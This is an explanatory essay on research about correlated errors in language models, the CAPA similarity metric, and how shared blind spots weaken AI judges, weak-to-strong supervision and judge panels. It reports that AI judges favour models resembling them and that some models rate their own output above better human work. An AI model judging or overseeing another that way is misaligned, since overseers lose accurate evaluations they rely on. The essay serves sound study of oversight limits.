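# "Great Models Think Alike": correlated errors in language models and the limits of AI oversight

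## What does the paper argue, and how does it measure whether two models err alike?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from large bodies of existing text. Building one also takes a great deal of human labour. People write or label training examples, and they grade the model's answers so that developers can tell whether a new version is better than the last. This labour is slow and expensive, and it gets scarcer as models improve, since fewer people can spot an error in a graduate-level physics answer than in a spelling test. Developers have therefore handed much of the work to other language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI oversight" for using language models to evaluate other models or label their training data. The paper is about the risk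 that the overseeing model makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees.

In evaluation, the overseer is an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers (usually called "LLM-as-a-judge"). Public leaderboards such as Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval 2.0 rank models this way. In training, the paper focuses on weak-to-strong training, in which a larger student model trains on labels from a smaller supervisor model. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up and found that the student can end up more accurate than its supervisor. It is not obvious why a student with 60% accuracy should reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with only 70%.

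The term "AI oversight" resembles the older term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work humans cannot easily check unaided. Scalable oversight normally involves a person who uses AI tools to help. AI oversight in the paper's sense need not involve a person, and it includes much routine engineering that people wouldn't usually call a safety measure.

The paper has nine authors, most of them at research institutes in Tübingen or at IIIT Hyderabad. Shashwat Goel conceived the project and proposed its measure of similarity. The paper first appeared in February 2025 and was a spotlight poster that July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

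### The argument

The argument runs in four steps:

1. An AI judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, even after allowing for how accurate those models are. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, a term from research on recruiters who prefer candidates with skills like their own.
2. A student model gains less from a supervisor whose errors resemble its own. Such a supervisor has less complementary knowledge to pass on, meaning things that it gets right and the student does not.
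3. Models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable.
4. AI oversight therefore weakens just as people come to rely on it more, because the mistakes of capable models are the ones that humans find hardest to catch.

Goel and colleagues support their claims about judges, students and the trend in errors with experiments. They infer their conclusion about oversight from those results and a forecast of how developers will behave, and the conclusion is only about what could follow if the trend continues. Every experiment depends on a single number for how similarly two models err, so a reader who misunderstands that number will misread all the results.

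### Why raw agreement misleads

Researchers can compare models by their internals, such as weights and activations, or only by their outputs for a given input. Goel and colleagues compare outputs, which lets them include models with quite different internals and models whose weights are private. They also cite an argument by Geirhos and colleagues that systems with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so shared mistakes can be a rough sign of similar mechanisms.

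Counting how often two models are both right or both wrong on the same test doesn't alone show whether they err alike, because accurate models overlap a lot even when their errors are unrelated. Suppose two models each have 90% accuracy and make errors independently. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. For two models with 50% accuracy, the same calculation gives 50%. An overlap of 82% is therefore strong evidence of similarity between the less accurate models, but no evidence of it between the more accurate ones.

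Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann dealt with this in 2020, when they wanted to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Their measure, error consistency, is

$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed overlap, meaning the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{exp}$ is the overlap expected if their errors were independent. The numerator is the overlap beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible overlap beyond chance. For two models that overlap on 82% of questions, $k$ is 0 if both have 90% accuracy and 0.64 if both have 50%.

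Error consistency has two faults when applied to language models taking multiple-choice tests. One is that it is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Two models that fail on exactly the same half of a test have an error consistency of 1, the maximum, even if they never choose the same wrong option.

The other fault is that it ignores the probability a language model assigns to each option. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their predictions are nearly identical, but the measure counts them as disagreeing because their top answers differ. It also treats a model that is 99% sure of an option the same as one that is 51% sure of it.

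### How CAPA works

Their replacement is CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement and written $\kappa_p$. It keeps the shape of error consistency and changes both ingredients. Observed agreement becomes

$$c^{p}_{obs} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{n_q} p_1(q,i)\, p_2(q,i)$$

$N$ is the number of questions on the test, and $n_q$ is the number of options in question $q$. The two models assign probabilities $p_1(q,i)$ and $p_2(q,i)$ to option $i$ of that question. Multiplying these gives the chance that both models would choose that option if each drew an answer at random according to its own probabilities. Summing over the options gives the chance that they would choose the same one, and the outer sum averages this over the test. The calculation does not yet use the correct answers.

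The key comes in with chance agreement:

$$c^{p}_{exp} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + (1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2) \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_q - 1}$$

$\bar{p}_1$ is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct option, averaged over all questions, and $\bar{p}_2$ is the same for the second model. These averages replace the accuracies. Question $q$ has $n_q$ options, of which $n_q - 1$ are wrong. The first term is chance agreement on the right answer. The second is chance agreement on a wrong answer, assuming that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. On a four-option question, two such models that both miss the right answer choose the same wrong one a third of the time. Without the correction for the number of wrong options, the formula would imply that two models always choose the same wrong option when both err.

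The paper assumes an even spread, rather than using how often each model picks A, B, C or D, because the letters carry no meaning. A test-setter can shuffle the options of any question, so "B" is not a stable category that a model could have a general preference for, and there is nothing to adjust for.

The last step is the familiar ratio:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^{p}_{obs} - c^{p}_{exp}}{1 - c^{p}_{exp}}$$

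A value of 0 means the two models agree as much as independent models with the same average probability on the right answer. Positive values mean they agree more than that, and negative values mean they agree less. For sets of three or more models, the metric averages the observed agreement and the expected agreement over all pairs.

Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions, each with two options. The first option is correct on question one, and the second is correct on question two.

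| | Question 1 (first option correct) | Question 2 (second option correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 |

On two questions with two options each, Model 1 assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the correct option, and Model 2 assigns 0.7 and 0.4. The models agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on the first question and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on the second, so observed agreement averages 0.61. Both models assign the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. The correction for the number of options has no effect here because each question has only one wrong option. CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.21. Error consistency for the same pair is 1, because both models get the first question right and the second one wrong.

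### Confidence gets into the number

A model compared with itself usually scores below 1 on CAPA, so a score of 0.21 does not necessarily mean that two models are only slightly alike. For example, if a model assigns 0.7 to the right answer on every two-option question, its observed agreement with itself is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Its average probability on the correct option is 0.7, so chance agreement is also 0.58, and CAPA is 0.

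The same thing happens to models that make mistakes, unlike this one, whose top answer is always right. Suppose a model puts 0.7 on its favourite option each time and is right on 70% of questions, so its confidence matches its accuracy. By the formula, it scores about 0.14 against itself. If its choices stay the same but its confidence rises to 0.99, the score rises to about 0.95. This is because observed agreement is the chance that two random draws match, and two draws from a hesitant model often differ. CAPA therefore reflects how confident the two models are as well as how alike they are.

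*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), which Goel co-authored, used CAPA to study whether models answer consistently across 20 languages. Its appendix gives an example in which two models answer three questions with three options each. Both models always give the same top option a probability of 0.5, but one gives 0.45 to the second option and 0.05 to the third, while the other reverses these. Observed agreement is 0.295 and expected agreement is 0.375, so CAPA is −0.128. The models therefore score as less similar than chance would predict, even though they would choose the same answer to every question. The score is low partly because they disagree about the runner-up, and partly because each spreads its probability across several options. Either model would score only 0.128 against itself.

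This probably matters outside toy cases. Goel and colleagues took each model's probabilities for the answer options from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and rescaled them to sum to one. They found that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, had roughly appropriate confidence, while models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. By the arithmetic above, two overconfident models can score well above two base models that choose exactly the same options.

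CAPA also has a version that uses only top answers. It assigns probability 1 to the option that a model picks and 0 to the rest. The averages $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ then become ordinary accuracies, and any model that is right on some questions and wrong on others scores exactly 1 against itself. On two-option questions, this version equals error consistency. With more options, it also distinguishes between two models picking the same wrong option and picking different ones. For the two models that fail on the same half of a four-option test, it gives 1 if their wrong options always match and 0.25 if they never do. However, this version brings back the 0.49-against-0.51 problem. Goel and colleagues prefer the probabilistic version and report that their main trends also appear under alternative measures, though more noisily. It seems wise to look at both versions, since a gap between them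 suggests that the models' confidence is affecting the score.

### What else the number leaves open

Negative CAPA values are hard to use. CAPA can range from −1 to 1, but it approaches −1 only when two models almost never agree and their expected agreement is one half. Goel and colleagues simulated a model that always puts 0.99 on the first of two options and is right 90% of the time. They paired it with a second model that gradually shifts to putting 0.99 on the other option. By the end, the two disagree almost completely, but their CAPA is only about −0.21. They suggest a rescaled version for uses such as preference judgements, where models can be directly opposed. They consider the problem unimportant for models that are all meant to give correct answers, which seems fair.

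The baseline of independent models has a more serious problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, point out that CAPA and their own measure both treat all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and so more attractive to a good model, and that neither measure allows for some questions being harder than others. The effect can be large. Suppose that half of a two-option test is so easy that two models always get it right, while on the other half each model is independently right half the time. Both have 75% accuracy. Their top answers match on 75% of questions against an expected 62.5%, so the top-answer version of CAPA is 0.33, even though the models have nothing in common except which questions they find hard. This may still be bad enough for an overseer, because a judge that fails wherever the student fails is little use whatever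 the reason. But a positive CAPA does not by itself show that two models share training data, methods or ways of thinking.

Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a four-option test, two models picking at random among the wrong options would agree one time in three. Calculating this rate doesn't require probabilities, and questions that both models get right cannot inflate it. But it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Kim and colleagues say that CAPA may be preferable when probabilities are available.

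More recently, Tieman and Markou (2026) objected in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that CAPA counts agreement whether the models are right or wrong, whereas a second model is there to help when the first one fails. This objection has limited force, at least for top answers, because once the accuracies are fixed, agreement on right answers and joint failure rise together. If two models with 90% accuracy are both right on 88% of questions instead of the 81% that chance predicts, they must both be wrong on 8% instead of 1%. Still, someone choosing a judge cannot learn from a single score whether two models fail on the same questions, give the same wrong answers when they do, or both.

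Tieman and Markou propose a measure that focuses on failure. They draw five answers per question from each model, giving up to 25 pairings, and discard those in which both answers are right. Their score is the share of the remaining pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They estimate chance agreement from the other models in the study. If those models' wrong answers also tend to coincide on a question, the question has a tempting wrong option, so the expected agreement goes up. This avoids assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options, but it only partly accounts for question difficulty, because the baseline still uses each model's error rate over the whole test, as if errors fell evenly across questions. Tieman and Markou concede that their score also mixes failing together with choosing the same wrong answer.

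All of these measures need answers that a program can compare. Goel and colleagues define CAPA for multiple-choice questions and use it only for those. For open questions with checkable answers, such as a number or a name, they describe a variant in their appendix that compares only the final answers. They set chance agreement to the product of the two accuracies, reasoning that two independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer when the possible wrong answers are unlimited. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this variant with six questions. Two models both get five right and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Observed agreement is 5/6 and expected agreement is 25/36, so the score is about 0.45, whereas error consistency would again be 1.

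The paper's similarity scores describe how models choose from a list. The paper has no measure for essays, advice or chains of reasoning, because researchers have no settled way to decide whether two long answers agree. It therefore can't study similarity in debate, where models argue opposing sides before a judge, or in process supervision, where the overseer checks each step of a solution. The scores also don't cover free text, which is most of what people ask of language models.

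## Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Developers could deal with similarity by choosing a judge or supervisor that makes different mistakes, so the paper's warning depends on one becoming harder to find as models improve. To test whether this happens, Goel and colleagues used 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard 2, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, which also publishes each model's answer to every question. The models varied greatly in size. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has more than 400 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Pythia 160M.

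The models' answers came from two tests. MMLU-Pro has exam-style questions in 14 subjects, mostly with ten options each, and the analysis used 11,828 of them. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of tasks that earlier language models did poorly on, 23 of which work as multiple choice. Goel and colleagues divided the models by accuracy into five groups of about 26. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. Comparing within groups keeps the paired models' accuracies close. They excluded pairs from the same developer because a company often trains one of its models from another.

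Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Scores on the latter are noisier because each task has at most 250 questions. Goel and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but the 130 points carry less information than 130 independent points would, because models in the same group share most of their comparison partners and many belong to the same few families. The analysis also covers only pairs of similar ability, so it doesn't directly address a weak model overseeing a strong one.

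### Possible causes

Goel and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of why this happens. They found that CAPA rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained further to follow instructions than among base models, and they suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. Confidence could explain part of the difference, since instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident and CAPA rises with confidence.

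Later work gives some support to the idea that this stage of training makes models more alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models and found that they converge on the same few words. In three series of models whose intermediate training stages could be compared, the largest step towards convergence came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example responses. This step favoured answers that the base model already preferred. But the questions were matters of taste, such as naming a cheese, and models that agree on those may not make the same mistakes.

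Goel and colleagues also compared models with different architectures. Most current language models are transformers, which process each word by comparing it with the words before it. Mamba, an alternative design, carries forward a running summary of the text. The researchers compared Falcon3 Mamba 7B with a transformer from the same developer, and both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy.

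| CAPA between | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse, and that training data and fine-tuning may matter more. The same numbers could support a more hopeful reading, since swapping the Falcon transformer for Falcon Mamba cuts similarity to the Llama and Mistral models by more than half in every case. But the comparison covers only one Mamba model, in two versions, and doesn't correct for confidence, so the evidence for either reading is weak.

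### Kim and colleagues' measurements

At about the same time, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average over pairs of 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that includes private models such as GPT and Claude, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. Their average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

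In their third dataset, which was about hiring, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand, treated those ratings as correct, and measured whether two models erred in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's shared errors, with the other features held fixed. The last row below combines their three coefficients for accuracy, one for each model and one for the two together.

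| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The first two columns are rates of agreement on wrong answers, and the third is a correlation. In all three, pairs of more accurate models share more errors, even after controlling for whether the same company made both models. On HELM, accuracy has a much larger effect than sharing a company. On the Hugging Face data, it has a smaller effect than sharing an architecture, and the effect appears mainly among the better models. The same coefficients give 0.394 for two models one standard deviation below average, almost the same as for two average models.

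The Hugging Face column does little to confirm Goel and colleagues' result, because it comes from the same leaderboard and one of the same tests. The separate evidence comes from HELM and the résumés. Leaving out pairs from the same developer may not remove every pair of closely related models. In HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

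### Could question difficulty produce the trend?

CAPA doesn't adjust for question difficulty, so it can be positive even when two models' answers are independent at each level of difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard two-option questions, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, independently within each group. They match on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. Their accuracy is 70%, so the expected match is 58%, and the top-answer version of CAPA is (0.66 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.19.

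For the trend, what matters is whether this effect grows with capability. On a two-option test, if both models have the same probability $s$ of answering a given question correctly and are otherwise independent, the top-answer score simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{m(1-m)}$$

where $m$ is their accuracy over the whole test and $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is how much $s$ varies between questions. Two models that guess at everything have $s = 0.5$ throughout, so the variance and the score are both 0. If they improve to 90% on the easy questions, the score rises to 0.19, but it need not keep rising. At 99% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, it is back down to 0.10. Difficulty could therefore produce an upward trend among weak models, and the weakest of the 130 were probably close to guessing on MMLU-Pro.

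Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty was a confounder. They ranked questions by the share of models that answered correctly, split them into bands of similar difficulty, and computed the average similarity in each band. Similarity was roughly level across bands, with a slight rise on the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty is not a significant confounder. The result is evidence against the idea that similarity comes only from the hardest questions, or only from the contrast between easy and hard ones. But each average combines all five accuracy groups, so it doesn't show whether strong models are more alike than weak ones within a band. Plotting similarity against accuracy within each band would have answered that question much more directly.

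The most serious challenge comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026). Garg also co-wrote Kim and colleagues' paper. The three reanalysed HELM and the Hugging Face data with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They then measured how much models agreed beyond what ability and difficulty predict. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

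This doesn't settle the matter, because the method estimates question difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with OpenAI's models. These presumably share much of their design and training data, yet they show almost no excess correlation until other companies' models are added to the sample. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They cannot tell whether HELM's models are truly independent or too alike for the method to detect their similarity.

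Some similarity remains in the Hugging Face data, which has more varied models. The models form two clusters that correspond to developer or model family, but not closely to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This is good evidence that related models share more errors than question difficulty explains, but it doesn't particularly support a trend with capability. Jo and colleagues did not test that trend under their baseline, so how much of it would remain is unknown.

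### Could confidence produce it?

More capable models may also be more confident, which would raise CAPA even if their choices were no more alike. But confidence doesn't seem to explain the trend by itself. Goel and colleagues still find it when they use only each model's top answer, and when they use error consistency, which ignores confidence. Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't use probabilities either. Confidence may still affect how steep the trend looks, and how much it differs between base and instruction-tuned models.

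The trend did not appear when Goel and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two models' full probability distributions over the options. The distance stayed flat and noisy as accuracy rose. But it is a poor test of shared mistakes, because it counts shared ignorance as similarity and could easily hide a rise in shared errors. Two weak models that spread their probability evenly over ten options have a distance of 0, the closest possible, even though answers drawn from them would match only a tenth of the time. CAPA gives the same pair a score of 0, which means no similarity beyond chance.

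### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

Models built separately may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting. These shared answers are still mistakes, but measures that assume errors are spread evenly over the wrong options count them as excess similarity. Jo and colleagues account for this by estimating a separate difficulty for each answer option.

Errors in the answer key are different. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the truly correct answer count as making the same mistake, and better models will do this more often. Consider a ten-option test on which 5% of the keys are wrong. Two models independently find the true answer with some probability, and otherwise guess evenly among the other options. The formulas then give the following:

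| Chance that each model finds the true answer | Same "wrong" answer when both count as wrong | CAPA (top answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 26% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 71% | 0.29 |

These models share no real errors, yet both measures rise with capability. But the effect is small at 50% accuracy, which is near the top of the range in the Hugging Face data. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the stronger models there, scored about 51% on a filtered version of MMLU-Pro. An error rate of around 5% in the answer key could not explain why the Hugging Face models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Such errors would matter more on HELM, whose questions are easier, and most for models much stronger than the ones in either study.

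Goel and colleagues' filtering of MMLU-Pro does not deal with this, because they only checked that each question's text and answer key were the same in every model's file, not that the key was right. The résumé data has a similar weakness. Any oddity in the human ratings looks like an error shared by every model, and these oddities make up a larger share of a model's apparent error when the model makes few mistakes of its own.

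### How much variety is left?

Even if the trend is real, capable models might still differ enough to be useful checks on one another. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, using four versions of the prompt. The models ranged from 1 billion to 141 billion parameters and included leading commercial ones. The study found real similarity between models, but it was rare for every model to turn down the same person, and rewording the prompt produced some variety even within one model.

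Gorecki and Hardt's result is more reassuring than Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the simulation's design, since all the firms were hiring for the same job and would therefore consider the same candidates weak. Gorecki and Hardt's result is also about how much variety exists, and there can be plenty of variety even as the most capable models grow more alike.

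Tieman and Markou provide some evidence that capability alone does not determine how much two models fail together. They estimated how different two models' responses are by how much smaller the responses become when compressed together rather than separately, and subtracted the part that remained when they shuffled the characters. Across 38 models and ten tests, this measure predicted correlated failure even after they controlled for capability and similarity of meaning. Equally capable overseers may therefore differ in how much they fail together with the model they oversee, so the choice between them may matter.

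### Newer models

The 130 models in the original test all date from early 2025 or before and have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from six families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro.

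For each pair, they used the other 16 models' answers to estimate how hard each question was and how likely models were to choose each wrong option. They then looked for more joint failures and matching wrong answers than these estimates predicted. Their measure of joint failure gives more weight to easy questions, because difficulty is a less likely explanation when two capable models both get those wrong. They found significant dependence within model families and between them, including among the three newest models named above.

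This is better evidence than a raw count of shared errors, but wrong answer keys remain a problem. The other models include much older ones, such as Qwen 1.5, so on a question with a wrong key, the strongest models may agree on the true answer while weaker ones give varied answers. The method would then count the strong models' agreement as a shared error. One result suggests that wrong keys are not the whole explanation. Pairs with more dependence between their MMLU-Pro answers also tended to show more over-endorsement when one model judged the other's answers to maths problems from a different test, with rank correlations of about 0.45. Faults in MMLU-Pro's key are unlikely to cause that on their own.

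Kuai and colleagues do not test whether dependence increases with capability, and they leave the question of how it changes over time to future work. Apparently nobody has yet repeated the trend test on the leading models of 2026, so applying the result to them means extrapolating from models that got at most about half of MMLU-Pro right. A useful repeat would need harder questions with carefully checked answer keys, and would need to compare strong and weak models on questions of similar difficulty.

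## Does similarity mislead AI judges, alone or in panels?

Suppose an AI judge has no answer key, so it answers each question itself and credits only the answers that match its own. It gets 70 of 100 questions right. Models A and B each get 50 right, including 45 that the judge also got right. On the 30 questions the judge got wrong, A gives the same wrong answer as the judge 20 times and B does so 5 times. A therefore scores 45 + 20 = 65 and B scores 45 + 5 = 50, although they are equally accurate.

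B's score is correct only because the judge's errors cancel out. The judge credits five wrong answers and rejects five right ones. With a judge like this, a model's score is how often it agrees with the judge. If each question has four options, the top-answer version of CAPA between model and judge is 0.42 for A and 0.17 for B. Among equally accurate models, the one more similar to the judge always scores higher.

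Real judges may do better, since a model can sometimes recognise a right answer it would not have produced. Experiments are needed to show whether similarity still affects their scores.

### The paper's experiment

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models, using 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer options. The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families and had between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave the model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Each judge then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the options or a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of its answers that the judge marked right. The comparison excluded judges' scores of themselves.

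The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score averaged 0.84. Much of this could be legitimate, because a good judge should give better models higher scores, and better models tend to resemble these fairly capable judges. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for accuracy with a partial correlation. This method uses each model's accuracy to predict its score and its similarity to the judge, then correlates the differences between the actual and predicted values. A positive result means that models more similar to the judge than their accuracy predicts also tend to score higher than their accuracy predicts.

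The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. All nine were statistically significant, though the lowest was only barely so, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.60. In a separate regression, a model whose CAPA with the judge was 0.1 higher scored about 4 to 11 percentage points higher at the same accuracy, depending on the judge. The effect was generally larger with small judges. Most judges still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so the bias matters most when comparing models of similar ability.

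### Favouritism or shared ignorance?

The result may show shared ignorance more than favouritism, although the term "affinity bias" suggests that judges favour models like themselves. The judge in the invented example treats every model alike, yet it produces the same pattern because it credits any model that repeats its mistake. A test could separate the two explanations by looking only at wrong answers that differ from the judge's own. If the judge marked more of these as correct when they came from similar models, that would point to favouritism.

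The remedy depends on the cause. Rewriting all the answers in one neutral style might reduce favouritism based on style, but it would not help when the judge's own answer is wrong.

The control for accuracy also has a weakness. Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple choice, where the models answered directly, but the judges marked free-text answers that the models gave after reasoning step by step. Most models did 5–10% worse in free text, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well. These two groups make up 10 of the 39 models and five of the nine judges. A Qwen judge that gave a Qwen model more credit than that model's multiple-choice accuracy predicts might therefore have been partly right.

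This weakens the paper's opening example. Qwen2.5 72B scored Qwen2.5 7B at 71% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67%, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. Some of that reversal may reflect how well the smaller Qwen model did in free text. The Llama and Mistral judges show the effect too, so favouring their own family cannot be the whole explanation. But the mismatch between multiple-choice and free-text performance could also affect their results if these judges resemble the models that do well in free text.

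Goel and colleagues had five judges mark the free-text answers with the reference options in view. The majority vote was a better measure, but they used it only to check the data. Controlling for it would have removed most of the mismatch. They also acknowledge that their result is a correlation, and that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

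### Judging stronger models

Kim and colleagues ran a test similar to the invented example, but with real models. They took the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard, used its multiple-choice answers as the answer key, and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

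Both errors follow from the method. A judge that gets 70 of 100 questions right would give a perfect model a score of 70, because it rejects every right answer to a question it got wrong. A weak model loses less this way and has more wrong answers that might match the judge's. This is a problem for oversight, where the judge will often be weaker than the model it assesses. But the method gives the judge no chance to learn from the answer it is marking, so it probably exaggerates how much strong models lose. Kim and colleagues recommend using true answers to calibrate the scores for each pair of judge and model.

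### Models judging their own work

A judge model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes an early test in which models scored news summaries, including their own, from one to five. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's summary of the same article a 2, Claude 2's adjusted score was 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. Such a score alone can't show bias, because GPT-4's summary might have been better.

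Newer evidence compares models' work with people's. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades them as it would an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which Claude Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a clean, simple one. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that models preferred their own output to better human work.

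This example illustrates how a model's blind spots can affect both its work and its review of that work. A different model with the same blind spots may be no better as a reviewer. The example is not evidence of favouritism, because GPT-6 Astra was not comparing its work with anyone else's.

### What is a panel worth?

An obvious response is to ask several judges and take a majority vote. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, says that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, adding voters moves the majority's chance of being right toward 100%. With nine independent judges, each 70% accurate, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. If all nine made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 70%.

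A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, shows how much correlation costs. Count each judge's error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. Suppose that the $k$ judges' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right]$$

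For $n$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This equals $k$ when errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. It approaches $1/\rho$ as the panel grows, so a panel with an average correlation of 0.4 can never be equivalent to more than 2.5 independent judges. The correlation depends only on which verdicts are wrong, so unlike CAPA it doesn't account for confidence or distinguish between different wrong answers.

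*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective judges.

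Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), a task of choosing the more plausible of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI), and RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| | Main task (MNLI) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
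| Predicted accuracy if judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on the main task, and the margin was within the noise. But identifying the best member requires knowing some of the correct answers. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main task, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average.

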